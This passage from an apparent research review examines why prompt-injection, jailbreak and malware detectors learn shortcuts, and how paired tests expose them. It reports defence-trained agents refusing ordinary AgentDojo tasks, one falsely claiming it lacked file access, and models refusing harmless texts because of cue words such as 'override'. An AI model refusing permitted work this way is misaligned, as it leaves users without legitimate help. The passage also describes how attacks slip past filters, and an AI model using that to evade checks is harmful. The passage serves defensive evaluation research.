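In a follow-up, *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested the same defences on agents. They used 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a simulated environment where an agent handles things like bank transfers, travel bookings and office files. At the first step the agent has seen only its instructions and the user's request, so it has read no outside text that could contain an attack.

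Undefended models failed to produce a valid first action on 2–3% of tasks, compared with 76–77% for models trained with StruQ and 46–47% for those trained with SecAlign. The SecAlign models failed by refusing, in one case saying that they could not access files even though the prompt had given them a tool to do so. The StruQ models mostly produced malformed commands. Refusing an ordinary task is consistent with a learned shortcut, but a malformed command may only mean that fine-tuning damaged the model's ability to use tools.

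Agents normally try again after an error, up to a limit of ten steps in this experiment. Without a defence, Mistral completed 50.5% of the tasks, compared with 14.4% with StruQ and 1.0% with SecAlign. Li and Zhao describe a cascade in which the model repeats its first mistake until it runs out of steps. This fits Mistral better than Llama 3. With StruQ, Llama 3 failed the first step on 77% of tasks but still completed 80.4%, so it must have recovered from most of those failures. The researchers also added attack-like phrases to about 30% of the tool results, which may have caused some of the later failures.

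The pair also collected 61 harmless technical texts that defended models had refused and undefended ones had accepted. Because they selected the texts this way, the refusal rates can be used to compare the defences but not to estimate how common the problem is. Llama 3 with StruQ refused about 70% of the texts, whether or not they concerned security. With SecAlign, it refused 1 of the 30 texts that used words such as "override" in general contexts, but 14 of the 31 that used them alongside security vocabulary. The model had apparently learned from SecAlign to respond to a combination of cues, which is more selective than responding to single words but still not the same as recognising an attack.

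Defence training doesn't always cause these failures. Meta SecAlign, a later version built on Llama 3.1, produced a valid first action on 94.8% of tasks and completed 85.6%, about as many as undefended Llama 3.

### Is the concept missing, or only unused?

Wang and colleagues' results show that their activation classifiers relied heavily on surface form. The language models' activations may contain no general concept of harm, or they may contain one that the classifiers didn't learn to use because surface form was enough to separate the training examples.

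Wang and colleagues found some support for the first explanation when they plotted the internal values along the directions of greatest variation. The harmful prompts and their harmless copies fell in the same clusters, which they took as a sign that the values mainly reflect structure. But such a plot leaves out directions with less variation, and one of those could represent harm. A support vector machine would also favour form over harm if form varied more, because it maximises the margin between classes.

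When asked directly, three models classified 96.5–100% of harmful and harmless prompts correctly. Wang and colleagues concluded that the models understand harm but the classifiers fail to use that understanding. However, the researchers did not ask the models about the harmless copies, so the models' answers might also have depended on wording. Answering a direct question also requires further computation, so the answer may depend on information that was not yet present in the values the classifier received.

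Changing a model's internal values gives better evidence. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025) identified one direction in these values for harmfulness and another for refusal. Pushing the values along the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful. Pushing them along the refusal direction tended to make models refuse without changing their judgement of whether the request was harmful. A detector based on the harmfulness direction performed about as well as, or better than, Llama Guard 3 8B, a dedicated text filter.

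Other work also separates a model's judgement of harm from its response to harm. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that removing the weights a model uses to write harmful text leaves it able to detect and explain harm. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) removed the refusal direction from OLMo 3. Refusals fell from 25% to zero, while the model's score on moral judgements barely changed. Its refusals depended on a narrow signal for harm rather than on the broader information it used for moral judgements. Llama's refusals seemed to draw on more of that information, so results from one family of models may not hold for another.

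A high score on familiar data is weak evidence that a classifier has learned the human concept. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) argues that a model's internal values already contain safety information, because classifiers trained on them reached F1 scores of 83–99% on three benchmarks. (F1 combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct.) But Wang and colleagues' classifiers also scored very well on familiar data, and classifiers based on word counts did nearly as well.

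Kale and Vishwanath tested the second explanation more directly, on prompt injections in AgentDojo, by changing the training data and keeping the internal values the same. In the usual training data, the benign examples come from other points in the attacked conversations, so position and text length help to predict the label. A classifier using only seven numbers describing the conversation, such as the number and length of its messages, reached an AUC of 0.91–0.98.

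The researchers then added two kinds of benign example: the same point in the same task without the injection, and a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. The table shows how often the same type of classifier flagged harmless cases before and after this change, as medians over six models.

| Harmless test case | Usual training data | With added examples |
|---|---|---|
| Same point, no injection | 59% | 17% |
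| Harmless notice in the attack's formatting | 95% | 11% |
| Instruction to a human reader | 81% | 33% |

The classifier still caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, at a threshold that flagged 1% of the normal tool outputs in the training applications. The internal values contained enough information to avoid most of the earlier false alarms, so those alarms came largely from the training data. The classifier also raised fewer false alarms on instructions to human readers, such as a reminder to bring a laptop to a workshop, although the researchers had added no such examples.

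This does not prove that the classifier had learned what an injection is. A text filter trained on the same examples also improved, from flagging 81% of the harmless notices to flagging 4%, so the words alone were enough to tell the notices from attacks. AgentDojo also reuses attacker accounts, which both systems could have learned to recognise. In applications that the activation classifier had not seen in training, its false alarms stayed low, but at the default threshold it caught only 58% of attacks written without special formatting, down from 89%.

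A classifier can also fail because it reads the internal values in the wrong place. David, Fomin and LeVi added about three ordinary typing errors to each message. At a 1% false-positive rate, this cut the recall of a classifier that read a single position from 97.4% to 85.4%. The disturbance faded within about ten tokens (words or pieces of words). When the researchers added a short fixed text after the message and read the values there, recall fell by only 0.6 percentage points, because the information had survived the typing errors.

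In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added an instruction to classify the message. This raised the average AUC on datasets left out of training by 3–4 points for Llama and Gemma, and by less than one point for Qwen. Asking the model to choose between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking it to choose between "malicious" and "benign". Naming the categories should have helped more if the gain came from the model working out whether the message was malicious. David and Fomin therefore do not claim that their classifier detects harmfulness.

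Whether a language model refuses a prompt can also depend on a word's associations, in addition to what the request means. *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) took harmless prompts that models had refused and replaced one word in each with a synonym that had no association with harm. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models. Replacing a word that the paper's method had marked as unimportant changed the rate by at most two points. These results are weaker evidence about a model's concept of harm, because Zhao and colleagues found that a model's refusals can differ from its judgements of harm.

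Researchers could run a more direct test by adding some of Wang and colleagues' harmless copies to the training data as benign examples and retraining the classifier on the same internal values. They could then test it on harmful and harmless requests phrased in ways that were absent from training. If the classifier separated the two, that would suggest that the internal values contain a signal for harm that does not depend on phrasing. Training and testing a text filter on the same prompts would show how much of that success required the internal values.

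## Why a high test score does not reveal a shortcut

Wang and colleagues' activation classifiers were over 98% accurate on new prompts from their training sources but missed most harmful prompts from other collections. A developer who had run only the first test would have had no reason to expect the second result, and a larger test of the same kind would not have revealed the problem. The prompts in a held-out test come from the same sources as the training data, so a shortcut learned in training also works on the test.

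### Detectors that agree on the whole collection

Suppose one detector checks whether a program file is packed, and another checks whether it encrypts the user's documents without permission. If the packed files in a collection are exactly the ones that encrypt documents without permission, the two detectors classify every file in it the same way. They therefore get the same score on any test set drawn from that collection, however large. Telling the detectors apart would require files that have one property without the other.

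Most collections contain a few such files. A detector's accuracy is then a weighted average over the majority group, where the shortcut agrees with the true label, and the minority group, where it disagrees:

accuracy = m × (accuracy on majority) + (1 − m) × (accuracy on minority)

Here m is the majority group's share of the files. If m is 0.99, raising a detector's accuracy on the minority group from 0% to 100% adds only one percentage point to the overall score.

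Suppose packing matches the label in 99% of the collected files, so m is 0.99. The packing detector gets every majority file right and every minority file wrong, so it scores 99%. The behaviour detector is right on 98% of files in both groups; its mistakes include some backup tools. A company that picks the higher score will install the packing detector. At a site where packing no longer correlates with malice, m is 0.5, and the packing detector scores 50% while the behaviour detector still scores 98%. The ranking reverses if m drops from 0.99 to anything below 0.98.

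A bigger test set makes choosing the wrong detector more likely. If the two detectors make their errors independently, they disagree on about 3% of the collected files, and the packing detector is right on two-thirds of those. In a test of 200 files, the behaviour detector would still score higher about 15% of the time by luck, but in a test of 20,000 it almost never would.

The company could see the problem by scoring the minority group separately, where the packing detector gets 0% and the behaviour detector 98%. But it would first have to suspect packing. It would also need more than 200 test files, since only about two of those 200 would belong to the minority group.

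If two detectors never disagree in a test, the result limits how often they are likely to disagree on other files from the same collection. If they disagree on a share d of the collection, the chance that n files drawn at random from it include no disagreement is (1 − d)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when d is about 3/n, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. After 200 files without a disagreement, we can be 95% confident that the detectors disagree on at most 1.5% of the collection, and after 10,000 files, on at most 0.03%.

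This limit applies only to files from the same source as the test. Unpacked ransomware might make up one file in 10,000 in the collection but one in three at a customer's office. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial experienced, but *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends also asking how thoroughly the trial's investigators looked for them. Similarly, even a very large held-out test can include few or none of the cases where a shortcut fails.

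### Underspecification

The same training process could produce either the packing detector or the behaviour detector. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. The model a developer gets then depends on arbitrary choices such as the random seed, a number that determines things like the starting weights.

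The researchers distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, where using the spurious feature improves the score, so the most accurate model has to use it. They cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that used the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, which may have relied on information that wasn't in the image. The choice between 99% and 98% is also a structural failure, while the exact tie is underspecification.

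Retraining a model with only the random seed changed can help distinguish a purely structural failure from underspecification. If the failure is purely structural, all the retrained models should have the same fault. If the training process is underspecified, they may behave differently on a stress test, which uses inputs designed to check a particular behaviour.

In one experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of the language model BERT from different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy 20 times to identify whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 resulting models scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on ordinary test data. The stress test used sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either a person named by profession or someone else. The wording always determined the answer, but a model could also guess from the pronoun's gender. For each profession, the researchers measured how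 much a model's predictions changed with the pronoun's gender and compared this with the share of US workers in that profession who were women.

The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, depending on the model. Earlier work found 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of model, so changing the random seed affected the correlation about as much as changing the type of model. A model's ordinary test accuracy was almost unrelated to its reliance on gender (the rank correlation was 0.08), so choosing the most accurate of the 100 models would not have protected against that reliance.

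However, none of the models had a correlation near zero. The seed affected how closely each model followed the stereotype, but they all followed it to some extent, probably because of their training text. Underspecification therefore explains the differences between these models better than it explains the shortcut.

An earlier experiment found a much wider spread. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on ordinary test data ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. They then tested the models on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", which contain the same words but do not follow from each other. Accuracy on these ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. In the training data, sentences that share most of their words usually do follow from each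 other, so word overlap is a shortcut. Some of the models relied on it far more than others, which the ordinary test did not reveal.

D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress test result applies only to the trained model that was tested, not to every model produced by the same method. A company that retrains its malware detector every month would therefore have to repeat the stress test each time, even if the held-out score had not changed.

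In *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!*, Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) examined nine published models from eight papers on computer network tasks, such as detecting attacks and classifying encrypted traffic. All nine had F1 scores close to 1, the maximum. The researchers approximated each model with a decision tree that experts could read, and concluded that none could be trusted outside its original setting. They traced every problem to how the training data had been collected, generated, represented or used.

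The editorial describes all nine models as underspecified without separating two cases. A flaw in the data can make a shortcut perform as well as the core feature or better than it, and only equal performance is underspecification in D'Amour and colleagues' sense. The papers also came from an informal survey, so nine failures out of nine is not an estimate of how common the problem is.

### Leaving a source out

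A developer who does not know which shortcut to look for can test a detector on data from a source that was not in its training data, where the shortcut may no longer match the label. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used this approach to measure how much ordinary tests overstate the performance of activation classifiers for malicious prompts.

Fomin combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The prompts included direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, prompt injections, attempts to extract a secret password, and ordinary questions and emails. The main classifier was a logistic regression on Llama 3.1 8B's internal values at the end of the user's message.

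The ordinary test was five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data at random into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. Every dataset therefore contributes to both training and testing. The leave-one-source-out test, which Fomin calls leave-one-dataset-out, holds back one source in each round of training. Fomin merged two similar password datasets for this test, which left 17 sources and so 17 rounds.

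| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, source left out | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The last reported gap is slightly smaller than the 16.9-point difference between the two AUCs beside it. For Llama, the drop from 0.996 to 0.912 means the classifier ranked 88 in every 1,000 malicious-benign pairs in the wrong order, up from 4. Cross-validation also hid the differences between language models. All four scored above 0.99, but the two Qwen models did much worse than the others on unseen sources.

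Some of the gap may come from the way Fomin calculated the AUC, which pools scores from 17 separately trained classifiers. If one classifier tends to give higher scores than another, comparing prompts across them adds errors. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 for some left-out datasets to 0.73 for another. But pooling cannot explain the whole gap, because the AUC also varied when it was calculated separately for each left-out dataset that contained both malicious and benign prompts, from 0.655 to 0.994.

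Six of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious and five are entirely benign. These 11 contain 61% of the prompts, and for those prompts the source alone determines the label. Based on Fomin's figures for the size and make-up of each dataset, a program that could identify only which dataset a prompt came from, and always gave that dataset's more common label, would be right about 90% of the time.

The language model's internal values contain information about a prompt's source. Fomin trained a second classifier to identify which of 18 datasets each prompt came from. On the raw values that the main detector used, it was right 89.1% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Accuracy was 96.6% for a version that used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the internal values as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

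The Enron dataset consists of ordinary business emails. The classifier correctly accepted 99.2% of new Enron emails when it had trained on others from the dataset and 82.6% when it had trained on none, though the two figures come from different samples. Most of the other emails in the collection contained attacks, so without Enron the classifier may have learned to treat the format of an email as suspicious. If so, leaving a source out of training can create a new shortcut as well as expose an old one.

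### What the gap measures

Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Fomin removed 14 sparse-autoencoder features whose weights depended heavily on particular datasets, but the AUC changed by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features made up for the loss. Seven standard corrections did not close the gap either.

Recognising a prompt's source cannot explain the whole accuracy gap, because a gap remained on datasets that contained both malicious and harmless prompts. On five of these, leaving the dataset out of training lowered accuracy by an average of 12.5 points. Fomin excluded the sixth, BIPIA, which is 95% malicious, from this average. The classifier may have learned how each dataset's attacks differ from that dataset's harmless prompts, which would be a subtler shortcut. But the left-out dataset may also have contained attacks unlike any in the others, and a detector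 can fail on those without having learned a shortcut.

Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, found a large gap between test scores that fits this second explanation. Akhi wrote 5,441 prompts and tried to remove two likely shortcuts by putting both harmless and malicious instructions inside and outside quoted documents, and by including words such as "ignore" and "override" in harmless prompts too. A text filter trained on this collection scored 100% on a random split. Akhi then withheld three types of attack from training: encoded text, instructions split across variables, and attacks in other languages. The same kind of filter now scored 75.5%, compared with 66.0% for calling every prompt malicious.

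The filter caught about 18% of the encoded attacks. When Akhi added 24 examples of encoded and split attacks to the training data, accuracy on a subset of the test rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. The filter had mainly lacked examples of these attacks. The perfect score on the random split was also misleading because 70.1% of the test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt.

Unfamiliar attacks explain some of Fomin's other results less convincingly. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests. When Fomin left each one out of training but kept the other, the Llama classifier caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench. This suggests that more than the type of attack affects detection, but the comparison is not conclusive because the two datasets differ in content as well as style.

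*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested more directly whether the form of an input matters. Liu evaluated 15 publicly released prompt-injection detectors, setting each one's threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate. PIGuard did best on BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions hidden in emails, tables and code, where it caught 95.1% of the attacks, but it caught only 2.1% on the simulated agent tasks in AgentDojo. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 inputs from BIPIA. Liu found none of the test attacks among them, so the test was held out by the usual standard, but its inputs had the same form as the training inputs.

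PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of the 62 attacks in another benchmark, InjecAgent, though only as short prompts. Liu placed all 62 in product names returned by an online shop's database. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the cases that used an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those that used one of the other nine. Training on an attack's wording did not help PIGuard detect it in an unfamiliar setting. Nine attacks is a small sample, but the comparison keeps the surrounding text the same, which Fomin's test does not.

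Leave-one-source-out testing cannot reveal a shortcut that all the sources share. If malware is mostly packed and benign software is mostly unpacked in every collection, a detector that relies on packing will do well whichever collection is held out. Fomin warns that the test understates the problem when datasets share methods. The developer also has to train one detector per source, which takes minutes for logistic regression but could be impractical for a large fine-tuned model.

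Some developers now use the test as a routine check. *Gate AI* (2026) includes it among ten diagnostics for a detector of prompt attacks, alongside a check for near-duplicates and a test on paraphrases. Its main result still comes from ordinary cross-validation across 16 benchmarks.

### Discovery without a search

Arp and colleagues observe that security researchers usually treat machine learning as a black box, so spurious correlations often go unnoticed. A developer who does not look for shortcuts may still learn of one when the classifier fails in use, draws a complaint or is attacked. There is little direct evidence on how often this happens, but each of these ways of finding out has predictable limits.

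Missed attacks are the hardest failures to notice, because a detector that wrongly passes a file raises no alarm. People may discover the mistake only after the file does damage or another product catches it. Even a measured drop in performance is not enough to identify the cause. In *Malformer* (2026), two malware detectors were 68.2% and 51.6% accurate on a new set of files. A shortcut could explain these figures, but so could unfamiliar malware or a different mix of malicious and benign files.

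Waiting for failures takes no work from the developer before release, but the failures may harm customers, and they reveal problems only in situations that happen to arise. Deliberate probing takes staff time and computing before release, but it can include a combination that is rare today, such as unpacked ransomware.

False alarms are easier to notice because they interrupt someone's work. In Liu's tests, PIGuard flagged the message "Password updated." as an attack with a score of 1.00. At its default threshold, it would have stopped about 60% of AgentDojo's tasks even with no attack present, which a company would easily notice. Users were the ones who noticed that the toxicity classifier Perspective raised false alarms on identity terms.

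Complaints are most useful when a shortcut mainly affects harmless inputs. *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts* (2025) tested malware detectors on packed files from a different collection and found that the change of collection mainly affected the benign files. In such cases, honest software publishers might notice the problem first.

A company can stop complaints about false alarms by raising the detector's threshold, without finding their cause. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, set the thresholds of several jailbreak detectors to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless prompts. One detector, MTK, then flagged between 12% and 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the language model. Resetting the thresholds on real users' prompts brought false alarms closer to the target, but the detectors still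 missed many attacks from some families, even where their AUC was high. If a shortcut is causing the false alarms, a higher threshold makes them rarer but leaves the shortcut in place, and the detector also misses more attacks.

The number of complaints is also a poor measure of how common a fault is, because some people will not realise that a detector blocked them or will not bother to report it. Drug regulators have a similar problem with side effects that patients and doctors report voluntarily. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using the rate of such reports to estimate how often a side effect occurs. Testing a detector on a known number of harmless inputs gives an actual false-positive rate, but requires collecting and checking those inputs.

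An attacker may also find a shortcut by luck. Someone who keeps altering a malicious file until the scanner accepts it might unpack the file and not know that this was the change that mattered. Attackers may also try alterations that the company's own testers would not think of. But attackers look only for ways to get malicious inputs through, so they will not find shortcuts that cause only false alarms, and they have no reason to report what they find. If the company later recovers the file, it has one example of a failure and still has to work out which feature caused it.

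## Finding shortcuts by testing with altered inputs

A developer who suspects that a detector relies on a particular feature can change only that feature in an input and see whether the detector's decision changes. This is called a paired test because it compares the detector's output on the original and altered inputs.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer suspects that a company's prompt-injection filter reacts to the word "override" whatever the word refers to. The developer takes 400 benign prompts and writes two altered versions of each, one ending with the line "Project name: Override" and the other with "Project name: Overture". Both lines are harmless, so any alarm is false. "Overture" is the control because it has the same length and position as "Override", but attackers seldom use it.

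| Version | False alarms | New alarms | Alarms that disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | – | – |
| With "Override" | 92 | 83 | 3 |
| With "Overture" | 14 | 5 | 3 |

Adding "Override" raises the false-positive rate from 3% to 23%, a difference of 20 percentage points. The uncertainty in that figure depends on how many decisions changed in each direction. If b of the n prompts gained an alarm and c lost one, the effect and its 95% confidence interval are

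(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × (1/n) × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)

This is the simplest of the 13 methods that Erdoğan and Orekıcı Temel (2016) compare in *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*. It is unreliable for a few dozen inputs but adequate for 400. With b = 83 and c = 3, the interval runs from 15.9 to 24.1 points. The control word's effect is 0.5 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 1.9.

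The developer can also compare the two altered versions with each other. Suppose 82 prompts set off an alarm only with "Override" and 4 only with "Overture". The difference is 19.5 percentage points, with an interval from 15.4 to 23.6. This better estimates the effect of the word itself, because both versions contain an extra line.

The control rules out the possibility that the filter reacts to any added line, a longer prompt or the mention of a project. The filter might still react to any word that sounds like a command, not just "override". The developer could check this by trying project names such as "Restart" and "Delete".

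Published tests often give only the totals. As Hirji and Fagerland (2011) explain in *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data*, totals do not determine the interval for paired data. False alarms could rise from 12 to 14 because two decisions changed or because 26 did, and the margin of error would be 0.7 points in one case and 2.5 in the other. If a paper also gives the result of McNemar's test, the usual significance test for paired yes-or-no data, readers can work out the missing counts. The test statistic is

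z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

Hirji and Fagerland use an example with 60 matched pairs of hospital patients, in which 70% of one group and 50% of the other died. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the patient from the first group died, and c the number in which only the patient from the second group died. The death rates give b − c = 12, and the reported p-value corresponds to a z of 2.27, so b + c must be about 28, which makes b 20 and c 8. Of the several versions of McNemar's test, *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) favours the ordinary one or a variant called "mid-p" over the exact conditional test.

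The conclusion can depend on how many prompts stopped being flagged and how many became flagged, and these counts are missing. When Li and colleagues removed alarming words from 113 harmless prompts, Lakera Guard flagged about 12 fewer, a drop of 11 percentage points. If no prompt became flagged, the confidence interval for the drop would run from about 5 to 16 points. If 26 prompts stopped being flagged and 14 became flagged, the drop would be the same, but the interval would include zero.

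### Matching the size of the control change

Language models sometimes change their answers after almost any edit. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 on altered versions of 919 medical exam questions. The model changed 14.9% of its answers when the patient's gender was swapped and 14.1% when one sentence of each question was only reworded. The two rates were statistically indistinguishable, so the changes after the gender swap aren't by themselves evidence of gender bias.

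Larger edits change more answers, so the control has to match the size of the edit under test. In a medical triage task, Llama 3.1 8B changed 6% of its answers to one question when paraphrases altered 5% of the text, and 14% when they altered 60%. A developer who replaces one word and uses a fully rewritten prompt as the control could therefore miss a real effect. If the control edit is smaller than the tested edit, the developer could find an effect that isn't there.

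Yang and colleagues used matched paraphrases to repeat an earlier study that had found language models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Only 5 of their 120 tests were significant, all of them tests of colourful language on the smaller of two models. They also asked the same question repeatedly to measure how much the answers varied at random. Of 24 effects, 14 exceeded this random variation, but 12 of those were no larger than the effect of a paraphrase.

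These results do not rule out an influence of gender. The repeated study used only 100 patient descriptions, and a paraphrase can accidentally change the meaning, which makes a real effect harder to distinguish from the control. The method can detect strong effects, though. When the researchers swapped the gender terms and asked "Is this patient male?", one model changed 87% of its answers and the other changed 96%.

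Comparing scores as well as decisions makes a paired test more sensitive. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Making the person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, but it changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. In a detector with an alarm threshold of 0.5, an upward shift of the same size would trigger an alarm if it raised a score from 0.40 to 0.52, but not if it raised one from 0.20 to 0.29.

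### Other ways to alter an input

A developer can also remove or mask a suspect feature instead of adding one, for example by replacing a network address with zeros. But if no training example had an address of zero, the detector may react to the strange value rather than to the loss of the real one. Substituting a random address from other traffic avoids this, although the address may not fit the rest of the record.

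An edit can also keep an input's form and change its meaning, as when GPT-4o turned requests about bombs into requests about bread. The correct label changes, so a detector fails if its decision stays the same. Other edits keep the meaning and change the form, for example by paraphrasing a request or writing it in another dialect, and the decision should not change. A thorough test needs both kinds of edit, because a detector that flags everything would pass every paraphrase test but fail when an edit made a harmful request harmless.

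Ready-made sets of safe inputs with alarming words, such as XSTest, save developers from writing their own. NotInject, the set of harmless prompts that Li and colleagues used, applies the same idea to prompt injection. Every alarm on such a set is false, so anyone can compare detectors without further labelling. Developers also have to test harmful prompts that contain the same words, because a detector that flags nothing would get a perfect score on the safe ones.

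The prompts in these sets are not paired, so a high false-positive rate does not show which feature caused it. The prompts may also differ from ordinary ones in subject or style. Li and colleagues turned NotInject into a paired test by deleting the alarming words. They also describe a control that replaces the alarming word with a random technical term of similar length and the same part of speech. They report that the control terms did not raise refusals, but give no figures.

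### Program files that must still run

In malware detection, the altered file must still run and do the same things, or its correct label may change. Edits break a program file much more easily than they break a sentence. Its instructions refer to other parts of the file by position, so inserting a few bytes can make those references point to the wrong place. Changing a signed file also invalidates its signature, which adds a second difference between the two versions. Some programs check their own bytes and stop running if anything has changed.

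Packing is especially hard to isolate because, besides compressing the code, a packer often rearranges the file's sections and hides the list of system functions the program calls. The packed and unpacked versions may behave identically and still differ in most of their bytes. If a detector flags only the packed version, it is reacting to something that packing changed, but the test does not show what. Repeating the test with several packers would show whether the result depends on traces left by a particular packer.

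Test pairs are cleaner when the two versions differ only in bytes that never run. To test whether a classifier relies on padding, a developer could fill the slack space of benign programs with padding from malware, and fill the same space in control copies with padding from other benign programs. The two versions of each program would then have the same size, layout and instructions.

The developer still has to confirm that the behaviour is unchanged. Benign software is easier to check, because its publisher may have automated tests. Malware has to run in a sandbox, where much of it stops early, so two matching sandbox records may mean only that both versions stopped before doing anything.

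### Ranking the fields of a dataset

Developers get ideas for paired tests from customers' complaints, past attacks and their knowledge of how they collected the data. They can also use statistics to find more. In *Bias in the Shadows*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe BiasSeeker, a method that looks for suspicious fields in encrypted network traffic before anyone trains a model. A field is one item in a packet's record, such as the sender's address or the packet's length. BiasSeeker ranks the fields by how much each reveals about the label. The researchers applied it to 19 public datasets, whose labels include types of malware, apps and kinds of activity.

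The ranking is based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing a field's value reduces uncertainty about the label:

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) × ln[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))]

X is the field, Y is the label, and the sum covers every combination of their values. The fraction is the same lift that Facade estimates for an action and a context, so mutual information is the average logarithm of the lift.

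Mutual information overrates fields with many different values. If every packet had its own serial number, the number would identify the label of every packet in the collection but reveal nothing about new ones. BiasSeeker therefore uses adjusted mutual information (AMI):

AMI(X, Y) = (I(X; Y) − E[I]) / (max(H(X), H(Y)) − E[I])

E[I] is the average mutual information after someone shuffles the labels at random, and H is entropy, the uncertainty about a value before anyone sees it. AMI is the information beyond what chance would produce, divided by the maximum possible. The serial number is just as informative about shuffled labels as about the real ones, so its AMI is zero. A field has an AMI of 1 if its value determines the label and the label determines its value.

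BiasSeeker's users then examine the highest-ranked fields by hand and sort the suspicious ones into three types.

| Type | Examples | Reason for suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Data-leakage identifiers | Addresses, port numbers, server names | They may reveal how researchers collected or labelled the traffic |
| Relative artefacts | Sequence numbers, timestamps | Their absolute values are specific to a computer or session |
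| Task-agnostic fields | Window size, checksum, time to live | They depend on the network or the protocol more than on the program |

Each type needs a different check. For timestamps, the researchers replaced absolute values with differences and recalculated the AMI, which fell most for malware traffic. For window size, the amount of data a computer is willing to receive at once, they compared the same apps on a fast, stable network and a slow, unreliable one. The difference between the two distributions measured 2.36 for window size, compared with 0.05 to 0.53 for three other fields.

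They also masked suspect fields in six of the datasets and measured the accuracy of two classifiers, a pretrained neural network called NetMamba and a decision tree. Setting addresses and ports to zero lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of dataset and classifier, by 0.8 to 10.9 percentage points. The biggest drop was on ransomware traffic, where the decision tree's accuracy fell from 38.1% to 27.2%. The paper says that masking server names consistently lowered accuracy too, but in its results, accuracy rose in 4 of the 12 cases when the names were set to zero. Masking the other two types had mixed effects.

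These drops do not prove that addresses and ports are shortcuts, because masking a core feature would lower accuracy too. The researchers also appear to have trained the classifiers on masked data. If so, the drops show how well the remaining fields could replace the masked ones, not how much a classifier trained on the full data relied on the masked fields.

A high AMI is likewise only a reason to investigate. In the invented scanner's training files, packing has an AMI of about 0.76, and so does encrypting documents without permission, because each gives the right label for 960 of the 1,000 files. AMI therefore doesn't show which is the shortcut feature and which is the core feature. Wang, Xie and colleagues leave that decision to a person, who has to consider what the classifier is for. A server name may be a fair clue to which app is running but a fragile clue to malware, because malware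 authors can change servers.

AMI also describes the data rather than any particular classifier. On one set of VPN traffic, setting sequence and acknowledgement numbers to zero cut the neural network's accuracy from 96.2% to 85.7% but the tree's only from 96.6% to 95.2%, even though the AMI of these fields was the same for both.

### Asking a language model for hypotheses

BiasSeeker can rank only the fields that its software extracts, and text has no fixed list of fields. Several groups have therefore asked language models to suggest what to test. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) gave a language model training texts without their labels and asked it for surface patterns, each written as a rule that a computer could check. Their program kept the rules that correlated with a label in two separate parts of the data. One language model then rewrote texts to remove each pattern without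 changing the meaning, and another checked the result. The researchers measured how much the classifier's score changed.

They tried this on two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Of ten patterns that had passed the statistical filter, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. Neither measurably relied on a pattern in which one sentence contained "always" or "every" and the other "never" or "no", although this pattern was strongly correlated with one label. The odds of that label were ten times as high with the pattern as without it (an odds ratio of 10).

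The method also found features that simple counting missed. In a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, the ten words most closely linked to the label were all insults. The language model's rules covered six of the eight identity groups, such as religions and ethnic groups, recorded in the dataset's annotations, which were not part of its input. But the language model could suggest only patterns that fit a simple rule, which excludes features such as topic and style.

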